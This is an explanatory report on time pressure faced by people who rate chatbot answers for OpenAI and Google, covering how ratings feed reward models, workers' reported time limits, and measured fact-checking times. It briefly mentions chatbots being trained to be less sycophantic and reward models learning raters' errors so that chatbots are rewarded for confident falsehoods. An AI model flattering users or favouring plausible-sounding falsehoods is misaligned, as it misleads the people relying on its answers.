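# Time pressure on people who rate chatbot answers, and its effect on the factual accuracy of feedback data

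## How chatbot answers are rated and what the ratings are used for

Companies that build chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude pay people to read and judge the chatbots' answers. These raters may be contractors, agency employees or crowd workers who pick up small jobs on a website. Developers use the raters' judgments, called feedback data, to train new versions of a chatbot or test existing ones.

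Raters often have limited time for each task. Checking whether an answer is true usually takes longer than noticing whether it is polite or well laid out, so a time limit could make the feedback data less factually accurate, and the chatbot less accurate as a result. Few researchers have tested how changing the time limit affects ratings, and much of what people believe about the effect comes from raters' own accounts or from inference. Any effect on the chatbot would also depend on several steps, and evidence for one step would not establish the others.

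### One task, from prompt to submitted form

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), a report for the technology outlet 404 Media, describes a project at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in which hundreds of contractors read users' conversations with the chatbot and rate possible replies to them. The report draws on internal instruction guides, Slack channels and real prompts.

The rater picks a task from a dashboard, which shows a real user's prompt and sometimes the whole conversation. It may also show a "user memories summary", an overview of the user's past requests that can include where they live. The dashboard leaves out the username, and OpenAI runs the text through a filter meant to remove personal information. If the rater still sees personal information, or if the conversation raises a safety concern, the rater has to escalate the task.

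Then the rater writes down what the user seems to want. The rest of the task depends on this step, because a rater who misreads the request will mark down an answer that correctly addresses it.

The Italian technology site Punto Informatico, relaying the 404 Media report, describes the form in more detail. The form includes a one-sentence summary of the user's request. The rater compares four answers that ChatGPT generated for the same prompt and identifies at least three features that match or miss the behaviour OpenAI expects. The rater scores each answer from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (hard to improve). Raters are supposed to look more closely at medical, legal or financial answers that give no sources. Finally, the rater justifies the choice in writing.

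Another person may then check the rater's work. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* describes reviewers who audit other contractors on OpenAI assignments, some of which can involve more than 10,000 people.

If the conversation is 400 words long and each of the four answers is 300 (hypothetical but ordinary lengths), the rater must read 1,600 words before checking any facts or writing the justification. One reviewer called the work "very rote" and complained that the guidelines keep changing and often contradict themselves, according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*.

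Other rating jobs use a simpler layout. Kirn Gill II, who rates Google search results through the vendor Telus, described his work in *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study of US data workers by AWU-CWA, a union at Google's parent company, and TechEquity, an advocacy group. Google runs the same search through two versions of its algorithm and shows him the results side by side. He ranks them by how well they meet the user's needs and by the quality of the pages. Chatbot raters often see two answers side by side in the same way.

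### How a rating reaches the chatbot

For training, the basic unit of feedback is the preference label, which records that a rater judged one answer better than another. A side-by-side comparison produces one label directly, while scores can produce several. If a rater gives four answers scores of 7, 5, 5 and 2, the answers form six pairs, one of which is a tie, so a developer can extract five preference labels. Each answer is in three of the six pairs, so misjudging one answer can cause errors in as many as three labels.

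Training a chatbot involves far more answers than people could read, so developers build a reward model, which learns from preference labels to predict which answers raters would favour. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score. Developers train it on pairs of answers for which raters have already chosen the one they prefer. When the rejected answer's score is too high relative to the preferred answer's, a formula uses the discrepancy to slightly adjust the model's internal settings. After enough pairs, the reward model can give a plausible score to an answer that no rater has read.

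Next, the chatbot itself is trained. It writes answers to prompts, the reward model scores them based on patterns learned from human ratings, and the training procedure adjusts the chatbot's settings to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original chatbot, because otherwise it can learn to produce odd text that scores well but reads badly. The whole process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). AWU-CWA and TechEquity describe the raters' part as providing positive and negative signals that bring a system into line with clients' preferences. Raters and other data workers also write example answers for the chatbot to imitate, which is a separate technique called supervised fine-tuning.

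The basic version of this loop collects raters' preferences, and it includes no fact-checking unless the rater looks something up before filling in the form. The reward model usually starts as a language model trained on a lot of text, so it already carries some information about the world, but the labels push it towards whatever raters favoured, even if that was a confident falsehood.

Human ratings are only part of how companies train chatbots today. For computer code and much of mathematics, a developer can test answers automatically and reward the ones that pass. Questions about tenancy law or drug interactions seldom come with such a test, so a person or a model has to judge the answers.

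### Training a system and measuring one

Companies also collect some ratings only to measure how good a system is. Suppose raters prefer a new version of a chatbot to the old one on 540 of 1,000 prompts, and the developer releases the new version. The developer has used those ratings to compare the two versions, not to train a reward model or change the chatbot's settings.

Raters' mistakes have different effects depending on whether the ratings are used for measurement or training. In measurement, they can lead a company to release the less accurate version of a chatbot, or to believe that an update fixed a problem when it didn't. In training, the reward model learns to predict the mistakes, and the chatbot is then rewarded for matching them, even on prompts the raters never saw. The two uses overlap in practice, because a company that repeatedly keeps the version raters liked best is also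 shaping its chatbot around their preferences, though more slowly.

Companies and the people who describe the work disagree about which use applies to a given job, and the public wording seldom settles it. Casilli, in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, reposts a September 2025 Guardian investigation whose headline refers to thousands of people who "train" Google's AI. The investigation opens with Rachael Sawyer, a technical writer from Texas who took what she thought was a writing job in 2024 but instead rated AI output, including meeting notes and chats that Gemini had summarised. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers*, writes that Google's raters help "test and improve" search and AI results, a phrase that covers both uses.

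OpenAI's wording is about as broad. According to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, the company pointed reporters to a page on its site where it states that humans may review content to "improve model performance". Cox describes the contractors as training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic, meaning less prone to flattering the user, which suggests that their ratings are used for training. The form could look the same whether or not they are, so a rater filling it in has no obvious way to tell.

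### Accuracy among the other qualities on the form

Raters have to weigh factual accuracy along with several other criteria. An OpenAI guide that Cox quotes calls for "helpful and accurate assistance" in a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". OpenAI wants fewer emojis, less flattery and less of the stock phrasing that raters' materials call "AI-speak". It also wants ChatGPT to stop writing as if it were a person, so ChatGPT can write "I found some information" but not "as a chef, I like to...".

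Some of these qualities take more work to judge than others. A rater can see emojis by looking at the page. To judge accuracy, the rater has to pick out the checkable claims, which are statements that can each be found true or false separately, and compare them with evidence that is mostly outside the answer. A short answer about aspirin might contain ten such claims, and each has to be checked because one can be false even if the other nine are true.

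OpenAI may expect little fact-checking from its Project Lily raters. Tom's Hardware reports that they flag obvious mistakes but do not otherwise grade factual accuracy. The outlet infers that at least one other team probably handles accuracy, which is a reasonable guess by an outsider. Raters look more closely at medical, legal and financial answers that lack sources, but this adds little fact-checking. A rater can notice that an answer cites nothing without finding out whether it is correct, and a citation that is present may not support the sentence it follows. Project Lily is therefore more useful as an example of a rating form than as evidence about fact-checking under time pressure.

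Even when raters check facts, a single overall score can hide what they found. For example, a rater might privately mark two answers out of 7 for accuracy, helpfulness and tone, then add up the marks with equal weight. The first answer contains a bad factual error but is very well written, so it gets 3, 6 and 7, for a total of 16. The second is correct but stiff, so it gets 7, 5 and 3, for a total of 15. The rater chooses the first answer, and the preference label records only that choice.

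Suppose a second rater checks nothing, assumes the first answer is true, and gives it 6 for accuracy and a total of 19, so it wins again. Both raters have submitted the same label, though one found the error and decided that other things outweighed it, while the other didn't know it was there. Neither a developer nor the reward model can distinguish the two cases from the label alone. The written justification might reveal the difference if somebody reads it. Separate scores for each quality would preserve more of that information but would add work to each task.

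A shortage of time may not be noticeable in the data, because a rater who skips checking an answer still submits a complete form with a plausible score.

### Kinds of time pressure, and who applies it

The most direct form of time pressure is a hard timer. When it runs out, the task closes, and the rater either submits whatever they have finished or loses the task.

An average estimated time (AET) is the time that an employer or client expects a rating task to take. The task doesn't close when the rater goes past it, but employers often treat the AET as a target or as a cap on pay. Under a cap, raters who take longer earn less per hour. At 15 dollars an hour, the median wage in the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, a task with a ten-minute AET pays 2.50 dollars, so a rater who spends fifteen minutes on it earns 10 dollars an hour.

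In data annotation more broadly, including image labelling, the equivalent is average handling time. Chandhiramowuli's *How is Data Work for AI Counted (and accounted for)* draws on fieldwork in annotation centres to describe how this figure is set. The client and the vendor agree on it at the start of a project. AI companies push for a lower figure, and vendors try to resist unrealistic ones without damaging the relationship. Managers then track hourly targets and productivity scores. One senior manager in India gave six seconds as the "industry standard" for drawing a box around an object in a picture. That figure can't be assumed to apply to rating chatbot answers, but the bargaining behind it shows that a time allowance can be a commercial term as well as an estimate of how long careful work takes.

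A daily quota fixes the number of tasks in a shift, so raters can spend the minutes they save on easy tasks on harder ones. A strict time limit on every task rules this out. Outsiders may find it difficult to find out what the quota is. In an older dispute over text labelling at the outsourcing company Sama, LADbible relayed workers' accounts of 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama's spokesperson said the requirement was 70. If the work is spread evenly with no breaks, the workers' figures allow about two to three and a half minutes per passage, and Sama's figure allows nearly eight.

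Pay per task sets no time limit, but the rater bears the whole cost of taking longer. A one-dollar task pays 12 dollars an hour if it takes five minutes and 6 dollars an hour if it takes ten. Several of these arrangements can apply to the same job.

Raters often work for outside vendors rather than for the company whose chatbot they rate. The 160 respondents to a 2025 survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity named 28 vendors in total, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize. The organisers recruited through social media and worker networks, so the sample may lean towards people with grievances. GlobalLogic, which supplies raters for Google, hires some of its workers through at least seven other staffing firms.

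Punto Informatico reports that the recruitment agency Crossing Hurdles sends people to Mercor for Project Lily, and Mercor pays them. One worker in North America reported earning more than 50 dollars an hour, over three times the survey's median, so not all of this work is badly paid. But it can be insecure. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports dismissals of OpenAI contractors who had used AI to do their tasks.

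With so many firms between the developer and the raters, a developer that wants accurate ratings may never hear from the raters themselves. A rater who thinks the time limit is too short to check an answer can complain to the agency, but the agency may have had no part in setting the limit.

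## The time limits raters report

Most of what outsiders know about raters' time limits comes from raters who complained publicly or passed documents to journalists. A leaked instruction can show that a three-minute deadline existed, but not how many tasks had it or what happened to raters who missed it. Raters can describe how a deadline worked in practice, but only on the projects they saw, and readers can't check an anonymous account.

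Most accounts of time limits concern Google, whose raters have a union that helps them reach reporters and lawmakers. The smaller number of accounts from other companies doesn't mean their raters have more time.

### Bard in 2023

People who rated Google's search results began getting chatbot tasks in January 2023, as Google prepared to release Bard, Gemini's predecessor. Search Engine Land's *Google search quality raters shift focus to chatbot response rating* summarizes a 2023 investigation by the news site Insider, which quoted raters anonymously. The raters saw a prompt with two chatbot answers and had between 60 seconds and several minutes to pick the better one. At 240 words a minute, an ordinary reading speed, two answers of 100 words each take 50 seconds to read, so a 60-second limit leaves only 10 seconds for everything else, including looking things up.

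Some of these raters told Insider that they guessed, especially on technical subjects they didn't know. One said "three hours of research to complete a 60-second task" was a great way to frame the problem. The three hours is probably a figure of speech, since nobody seems to have timed the research.

In May 2023 Ed Stackhouse, a rater for the outsourcing firm Appen, made the same complaint under his own name. He wrote to Congress that the speed of the work could make Bard a "faulty" and "dangerous" product, according to Alba (2023), in *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*. On 31 May six Appen raters received dismissal notices. Appen's management cited "business conditions", but Alphabet Workers Union (2023) accused Google and Appen of firing them for speaking out. On 14 June the union filed charges with the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that handles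 such disputes. All six had their jobs back before the end of June. The episode helps explain why so many later raters asked reporters not to name them.

Alba's July 2023 Bloomberg article is the strongest evidence about Bard because it draws on internal documents as well as interviews with six current contract workers. The shortest deadline in the documents for auditing answers was three minutes, but Alba doesn't give the typical deadline. The workers said they also had to judge answers on subjects from medication doses to state laws without particular expertise in them.

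In the same documents, Google told raters to judge an answer's helpfulness by how specific, current and coherent it was, and to make sure it contained nothing inaccurate or misleading. But it asked them to look for misleading content using their "current knowledge or quick web search", and told them "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check". This wording applied to judgments of helpfulness, and other tasks may have required more. Alba reports that raters often had to decide whether an answer contained verifiable evidence, and one example in the instructions dealt with evidence about doses of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug.

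Another example was an answer to "Who is Michael Jackson?" that dated his film *Moonwalker* to 1983, five years too early. The guidelines described the date as "verifiably incorrect" but classed the error as minor in an answer to that question. Alex Hanna, research director at the Distributed AI Research Institute and a former Google AI ethicist, told Alba that it was still troubling for a chatbot to get main facts wrong.

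Google's position is reasonable if the only aim is to rate helpfulness, since a wrong film date matters little to a reader who wants to know who Jackson was. Under that position, though, the time limit can't fully explain errors like this one. A rater with an hour could have found the right date, followed the guidelines, and still treated the mistake as minor. More time would make such ratings more accurate only if the instructions also gave accuracy more weight.

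In *Statement from Ed Stackhouse* (September 2023), Stackhouse said raters often had two or three minutes for tasks he thought took ten minutes to verify. He also said the time allowed for AI tasks seemed random. His figure agrees with the three-minute deadline in the documents, which makes three minutes the best-supported limit in the record. However, he had also spoken to Alba and may have been describing the same tasks.

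### Gemini in 2024 and 2025

Later accounts come mainly from workers at GlobalLogic, which supplies raters for Gemini. The Guardian investigation that Casilli reposted in September 2025 draws on interviews with ten current and former workers there. According to workers, GlobalLogic started in 2023 with 25 "super raters", its term for raters with more specialised knowledge, and expanded that team to almost 2,000 before layoffs. Ten people can't represent a workforce of that size, but their accounts give more detail about the time limits than the Bard reports do.

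One anonymous rater, who started work in early 2024, said that her timer fell from 30 minutes per task to 15 about six months later. In that time she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words each, sometimes more. If a task contained two such responses, reading them at 240 words a minute would take about four minutes. That would leave 11 minutes for checking and filling in the form, down from 26 under the old timer, a cut of more than half.

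The rater said the change made her question the quality of her work. She did similar work under two time limits, which is close to the comparison a researcher would want, but the Guardian had no before-and-after measure of her accuracy.

Rachael Sawyer, a technical writer from Texas who spoke under her own name, told the Guardian she had a limit of ten minutes per task and dozens of tasks a day. Her job had shifted from rating Gemini's summaries to moderating violent and sexual material, so the limit may have applied to moderation.

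Rebecca Jackson-Artis, who also let the Guardian name her, joined GlobalLogic in autumn 2024 to work on an AI search product for shopping. She had no timer at first, and her managers told her to put quality ahead of quantity. Within days they asked why she had spent an hour on one task. Two months later, she said, a supervisor told her to "just get the numbers done". A case like hers would not appear in a list of official time limits, because the pressure came from her managers.

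An anonymous worker at Digitive, a staffing firm that supplies GlobalLogic, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that they fact-checked all day for Google projects and had five minutes per task. A former worker at Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, described projects that allowed an average of five minutes per task, even though some tasks required reading and grading a text as long as an essay.

Andrew Lauzon, a GlobalLogic super rater and union member, told the media outlet More Perfect Union in August 2025 that when raters didn't know something, GlobalLogic told them to ask Gemini and finish in five minutes instead of spending an hour on their own research. AWU-CWA and TechEquity quote his account. If Gemini had made a mistake in the answer being rated and repeated it when asked, the rater would have no reason to mark the answer down, and the rating would look like independent human confirmation.

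### The rule against skipping unfamiliar prompts

Until December 2024, GlobalLogic raters were asked to skip a Gemini prompt if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or mathematics. Google then reversed the instruction, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which relays a TechCrunch report based on internal guidance. The new wording was "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge". Raters were to judge the parts they understood and note that they lacked knowledge of the field. They could still skip tasks that were missing much of the information or contained harmful content that required a special consent form.

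The rule on skipping prompts is documented, but its effect on accuracy is inferred. One contractor objected that skipping had improved accuracy by passing a prompt to someone better qualified. A Google spokesperson replied that the change needn't affect Gemini's accuracy, because Google was asking raters to judge only what they understood, such as the formatting. But an anonymous super rater told the Guardian that he had recently been instructed to check the accuracy of answers to one question on astrophysics and one on mathematics, though he knew nothing about either subject.

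The rule matters for time pressure because raters usually need longer to check answers about subjects they don't know. A pharmacist might spot a wrong dose at once, while a novelist would have to find a reliable source and learn enough to understand it. When raters can't skip such answers, more of these slow checks fall to the people least able to finish them before the timer runs out. The harm would be smaller if Google ignored accuracy scores from raters who had noted their lack of expertise, but neither Engadget nor the Guardian reports what Google does with the notes.

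### A survey of American data workers

Between April and July 2025, AWU-CWA and TechEquity ran the only survey in this record. They tested the questionnaire on members of the Alphabet Workers Union before sending it out more widely. Of the 160 respondents, 15 also gave Zoom interviews, which lasted an hour on average. Respondents' job titles included AI trainer, search quality rater, content writer and internet safety evaluator, so the results describe data work in general as well as chatbot rating.

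About 69% of respondents had to meet an average estimated time (AET), and more than half of that group felt that AETs were often too short to complete the task accurately. If all 160 respondents answered the question, about 110 had an AET and at least 56 of them, roughly a third of the whole sample, often found it too short.

More than 60% escalated or skipped tasks at least once in a while because the AET was too short, and 33% did so frequently every week. AWU-CWA and TechEquity don't say whether these percentages refer to everyone or only to workers with an AET. Skipping may protect accuracy if the task goes to someone with more time or knowledge, but if the next rater has the same limit, they face the same problem. Skipping could also distort the feedback data, because the tasks that raters abandon are likely to be long and difficult.

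The organisers recruited through social media and worker networks, so the percentages are hard to apply to data workers in general. People who are angry about their deadlines have more reason to follow a union's posts and fill in its questionnaire. Suppose 1,000 raters have AETs and 300 of them think the limits are too short. If 15% of the unhappy raters respond but only 5% of the others do, there will be 45 unhappy responses and 35 others. About 56% of respondents would then be unhappy, compared with 30% of all the raters. A larger survey with the same recruitment would look more precise but be just as wrong.

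The bias could also be in the opposite direction, since raters who fear being fired may avoid any survey with a union's name on it. To find out, researchers would need to invite raters at random from vendors' payrolls, which would require the vendors' cooperation.

A smaller problem is that AWU-CWA and TechEquity put the share of independent contractors at 23% in one place and 19% in another, and describe 31% as "nearly a quarter". These errors don't directly affect the AET results, but they are a reason not to rely on any single percentage. The AET question also asked for an opinion, and nobody compared the respondents' ratings with correct answers. The survey does show that dozens of American data workers thought their time limits often prevented accurate work.

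### Shorter limits at an unnamed lab in 2026

In the most recent account, published in 2026 by the Turkish news site Bianet, a freelance communications specialist worked through a talent broker on a project for a leading AI lab. Bianet calls her Victoria because her contract includes confidentiality clauses. Soon after she started, the client sharply reduced the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for work that ran over the limit. The number of workers on the project tripled over the same period. She left after just over two months.

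The account comes from one person, identified by a pseudonym. Bianet doesn't name the lab or the broker, or say how many minutes the old and new limits allowed. The account still suggests that the complaint continued after the Google reports and wasn't confined to low-paid workers, since brokers of this kind recruit lawyers, bankers and other professionals.

The limits reported so far cover quite different jobs:

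| Period | Work | Time per task | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Choosing between two chatbot answers for Google | 60 seconds to several minutes | Anonymous raters, relayed by Search Engine Land |
| 2023 | Auditing Bard's answers | As short as 3 minutes | Documents seen by Alba |
| 2023 | Rating Bard's answers | Often 2 or 3 minutes | Named worker, Stackhouse |
| 2024 | Fact-checking and rating responses of about 500 words | 30 minutes, then 15 | Anonymous rater, in the article Casilli reposted |
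| 2024 to 2025 | Rating or moderating Gemini's output | 10 minutes | Named worker, Rachael Sawyer |
| 2025 | Fact-checking for Google projects | 5 minutes | Anonymous worker, interviewed by AWU-CWA and TechEquity |
| Reported in 2026 | Tasks for an unnamed lab | Reduced, minutes not given | Worker under a pseudonym, in Bianet |

The tasks in the table differ too much to show whether Google became more generous with time between 2023 and 2024. Fifteen minutes for two long responses may be tighter than three minutes for a single short one. Only the GlobalLogic rater and Victoria described a change in their own limits, and both limits got shorter. But raters whose limits got longer would have had less reason to contact a reporter.

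### How Google has replied

Google gave its fullest reply to Alba in July 2023. It said that it tests its AI products rigorously and has spent years refining its training and feedback processes to emphasise factuality and reduce bias. It suggested that some workers who worried about accuracy may have been rating tone, presentation or other qualities. It said the ratings are deliberately on a sliding scale, to give "more precise feedback to improve these models". It added that such ratings "don't directly impact the output of our models" and are far from its only way to promote accuracy.

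Google also denied being the raters' employer. It said that its suppliers decide pay, benefits, hours, task assignments and changes in employment, and that Appen was responsible for performance reviews. It called the dismissals a matter between Appen and its workers, and said it respected the workers' right to join a union. It disputed Stackhouse's claim that an automated system flagged raters for exceeding time targets. Appen didn't respond to Alba, and Accenture, another supplier, said it doesn't comment on work for clients.

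Google gave Engadget a similar reply in December 2024. It said that raters do many kinds of task across its products and give valuable feedback on style and format as well as content. Their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms", it said, but in aggregate help it measure how well its systems work. Google also pointed to FACTS Grounding, a new benchmark that checks whether a model's answers are accurate with respect to the material it was given and detailed enough to be useful. The benchmark doesn't depend on hurried raters, but it is less helpful for questions that come without source material.

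In September 2025 Google told the Guardian that its suppliers employ the raters and temporarily assign them to provide outside feedback. It called the ratings one of many aggregated data points for measuring its systems and repeated that they "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". GlobalLogic declined to comment.

Google does not dispute the length of a time limit in any of these statements. Its defence depends on how the ratings are used, which the word "directly" leaves unclear. Ratings used only for measurement can still influence which version Google releases, and ratings used for training also affect Gemini indirectly, through a reward model. The 2024 and 2025 statements describe measurement, while the 2023 statement refers to improving the models, which could mean either measurement or training.

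Raters who spoke to Alba and the Guardian said they didn't know where their feedback went, so they can't resolve the question. It's also unclear who sets the time limits. Google assigns responsibility for working conditions to its suppliers, but one Digitive worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that a manager of Google rating projects had demanded faster times because the vendor hadn't yet secured a project.

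### The missing records of time per rating

None of these documents, interviews and survey results shows how long raters at any laboratory spend on each rating, and a time limit is a poor substitute for that information. If most raters finish a ten-minute task in four minutes, extending the limit to fifteen would probably change little, but if half of them submit in the last thirty seconds, the limit is probably cutting their work short. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need the full distribution of times for each type of task, the limits that applied and the length of the answers. They would also need to check separately whether the hurried ratings were less accurate.

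A Telus worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that RatersHub, a platform for rating tasks, has a timer that tracks how long each task takes. Vendors that pay by AET or monitor handling times must keep similar records, but the published accounts don't include them.

In September 2023, Senator Markey's office (2023) published a letter from eight members of Congress to the heads of nine companies, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Scale AI. The lawmakers asked whether the companies track the time workers spend on each task when setting pay for piecework, and whether they have a process to ensure that the time they allow is "sufficient from a product accuracy standpoint". They requested written answers by 11 October 2023. The letter relies on a post by the Alphabet Workers Union for its claim that raters are short of time, so it isn't independent evidence of that claim.

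## How long it takes to check an answer

Several research teams have recorded how much time or money people needed to check model-written answers claim by claim, usually under easier conditions than raters have. These figures can help estimate how many errors a rater can catch within a time limit.

### The steps in a check

A rater starts by reading the answer and splitting it into checkable claims, and one sentence can contain many. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had people check short biographies written by language models. One sentence named three television programmes in which Ylona Garcia had appeared, and it split into eight claims, such as that she had appeared in a given programme and that the programme was a television show. Wikipedia supported her appearance in only one of the three. A rater who recognises that programme could easily accept the whole sentence.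 ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 claims on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims.

A rater who doesn't have time to check every claim then has to choose which ones to check, and some matter much more than others. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, collected answers to questions about misleading information that had spread on Japanese social media. The answer to one question, whether it is free to call an ambulance in Japan, contained the false claim that it normally costs money and also gave 119 as the number to call. Only the claim about cost answers the question. In the whole collection, about 25% of claims answered the question directly and 65% were supplementary.

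The rater then has to think of a search query, open some of the results and find the relevant passage. Niwa and colleagues searched in advance and gave their annotators up to ten web pages for each claim. The annotators used only 667 of the 10,011 different pages as evidence.

The rater also has to judge whether a source is reliable. Niwa and colleagues removed most of this work too by limiting the pages to 1,397 web domains, including those of government bodies, newspapers and listed companies. A rater searching the open web must judge reliability alone and check that the page is up to date. The correct answers to 46% of the questions in the collection could change over time.

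A rater who is given a source still has to read it. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* describes a Bard task that supplied AI-generated sentences with their sources. Google warned in its document that the answers might misrepresent the evidence or add information that wasn't in it. A GlobalLogic worker in the article that Casilli reposted said she rated answers for factuality (whether they were true) and groundedness (whether they cited accurate sources). A claim can be true even if the cited page doesn't support it, so the two ratings may need separate lookups.

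Finally, the rater decides whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. This can be slow when the rater has to rely on what a page leaves out. Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported claims by Perplexity, a chatbot with a search engine. For seven of them, an annotator had to read an entire Wikipedia page to find the problem, often because the page didn't mention something it would have included if the claim were true, such as an actress's role in a well-known film.

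### Measured checking times

The fastest figure comes from *MUCH* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2025), a collection of short factual answers in four languages. Annotators checked about 350 claims an hour, or one every ten seconds. The answers averaged only 97 characters, roughly a sentence, and each question came with a Wikipedia page that contained the correct answer. A program had already split the answers into claims at punctuation marks and common words, so many claims were only a few words long, and annotators just had to mark each one correct or incorrect. Ten seconds is therefore close to a lower bound, since it leaves out most of the searching and all of the splitting.

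Crowd workers in *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) took 129 seconds on average to mark the errors in one text, at a cost of about 50 cents. A model had written each text from structured data, so the workers could compare the text with the data and did not need to look for evidence elsewhere.

The biographies in Min and colleagues' study are more like an ordinary chatbot answer. They averaged 110 to 155 words and 26 to 41 claims, depending on the model. The team paid freelance fact-checkers who had passed a two-hour test 15 to 25 dollars an hour. Each biography cost about 4 dollars to check. If all of that went on wages, checking a biography took 10 to 16 minutes, or roughly 17 to 28 seconds per claim.

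That pace also depended on a lot of help. A language model first split each biography into claims, and people then corrected the split. The fact-checkers only had to consult Wikipedia, where one page often settled many claims about the same person. The team also put three biographies of one person in each task because it found that this saved time. If checking time grows in proportion to length, a 500-word answer would take between 35 minutes and an hour to check, even with this help.

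Niwa and colleagues' annotators worked more slowly. Three professionals each judged 1,952 claims, which took 294 hours in total, or about three minutes per judgment. The answers contained 11.3 claims on average, so one annotator needed about 34 minutes per answer. That time included reading the question and the answer, rating each claim's importance and copying out the passage they based their judgment on, but not splitting the answer into claims or finding the pages. The team also left out PDFs because checking documents dozens of pages long would have cost too much.

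The work cost 7.50 dollars per claim for all three annotators, or about 29 dollars per answer for each annotator. A ten-minute rating task pays 2.50 dollars at 15 dollars an hour. The comparison is inexact because Niwa and colleagues paid an outside company, which presumably had costs besides wages. But a developer that wanted this level of checking for every answer would need a much larger budget.

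Ed Stackhouse, the Appen rater who wrote to Congress about Bard, told the British technology site The Register that raters could get two minutes for something that would take 15 minutes to verify (interview relayed in Meyer, 2023, *A.I.’s exploitation of human workers could come back to bite it*). This is one worker's account, and he doesn't seem to have timed the work. Three months later he put the checking time at ten minutes. Both estimates are plausible for a paragraph full of names and dates, given how long Min and colleagues' fact-checkers seem to have taken, but they would be too high for an answer with one date in it.

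### How many errors a time limit lets through

Suppose a rater gets a 500-word answer with 20 checkable claims. Reading the answer takes two minutes. Checking each claim takes one minute, which is slower than in *FActScore* but three times as fast as in Niwa and colleagues' study. The rater picks claims at random, checks them without error, and spends no time filling in the form.

A rater has time for one check with a three-minute limit, three with a five-minute limit, and 13 with a 15-minute limit. A 30-minute limit is enough for all 20, with eight minutes to spare. The table shows the chance that the rater catches at least one false claim.

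| Time limit | Claims checked | If 1 of 20 is false | If 2 are false | If 4 are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 1 | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| 5 minutes | 3 | 15% | 28% | 51% |
| 15 minutes | 13 | 65% | 89% | 99% |
| 30 minutes | 20 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With one false claim, the chance of catching it is just the number of checks divided by 20. More generally, if an answer has n claims, m of them are false and the rater checks k, the chance of catching at least one false claim is:

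1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) means the number of ways to choose b things from a set of a things. There are C(n, k) ways to choose which k of the n claims to check. The rater misses every error only if all k chosen claims are true, which can happen in C(n − m, k) ways. The chance of missing every error is therefore C(n − m, k) / C(n, k), and the chance of catching at least one is 1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k).

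For example, if an answer makes 20 claims, two of them false, and a rater has time to check three at random within a five-minute limit, the chance that all three are true is 18/20 × 17/19 × 16/18, or about 72%. The rater therefore catches at least one error about 28% of the time, and both less than 2% of the time. Finding one error may be enough to mark an answer down, but judging which of two flawed answers is worse requires finding the others too.

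If raters accept every answer in which they find no error, these numbers also give the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that raters accept as correct. For answers with one false claim, this rate is 95% at three minutes, 85% at five and 35% at 15.

A short time limit does the most damage when an answer is nearly right. If four of an answer's 20 claims are false, a rater who has only five minutes still catches at least one about half the time. Niwa and colleagues found a similar error rate, with 21% of the claims that the annotators could settle being false, although the answers came from models released in 2023 and 2024. If newer chatbots make fewer mistakes per answer, a rater who checks the same number of random claims will miss a larger share of the answers that contain a mistake.

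More time doesn't help once the rater has finished, which in this example takes 22 minutes. Cutting the limit from 30 minutes to 22 therefore wouldn't reduce the chance of catching an error, but cutting it from 15 to five would lower the chance of catching a single error from 65% to 15%. It also takes longer to confirm that an answer is right than to find out that it's wrong. A rater who stops at the first error needs 10.5 checks on average to find the only false claim among 20, but needs all 20 to confirm that there isn't one.

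The results depend heavily on the assumption that each check takes one minute. If a check takes three minutes, a 15-minute limit allows four checks, and the chance of catching a single false claim falls from 65% to 20%. A 30-minute limit raises that chance to 45%. If a check takes ten seconds, a rater with a five-minute limit could check 18 claims and would catch the error 90% of the time. Five minutes could therefore be nearly enough for a short, familiar answer with the evidence attached, but far too little for one that needs research.

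### Choosing which claims to check

Raters are more likely to check a claim that looks wrong, so a few checks can catch many more errors than they would if the claims were chosen at random. Suppose a rater with a five-minute limit shortlists five suspicious claims out of the 20 and has time to check three of them. If the false claim is on the shortlist 80% of the time, the rater catches it 48% of the time, compared with 15% for random checks.

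But some errors don't look suspicious. If the false claim makes the shortlist only 10% of the time, the rater catches it 6% of the time. Picking five of the 20 claims at random would work better, because the shortlist would then include the false one 25% of the time. A rater's suspicions therefore help only if false claims look more suspicious than true ones, and chatbots can write both in the same confident style. Stackhouse told The Register that the biggest danger was that chatbots could mislead people while sounding convincing.

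*Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compared human annotators with AI judges that had access to checking tools, using pairs of long factual answers. The AI judges agreed with the correct labels more often than the people did. The paper suggests, as an untested intuition, that time limits and fatigue may have affected the people. It also cites Hosking and colleagues (2024), who found that the assertiveness of an answer can skew how many factual errors people think it contains.

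Raters could also use a claim's position and subject to decide what to check. In the model-written biographies that Min and colleagues checked, claims near the end were wrong more often than claims near the beginning. A rater who worked from the top down and ran out of time would therefore have checked the most accurate part. The models also did much worse on obscure people, with the share of ChatGPT's claims that Wikipedia supported falling from 80% to 16% as the subjects became more obscure. These were 2023 models, so the pattern may be weaker now, but it would have been a good reason to spend more time on obscure subjects.

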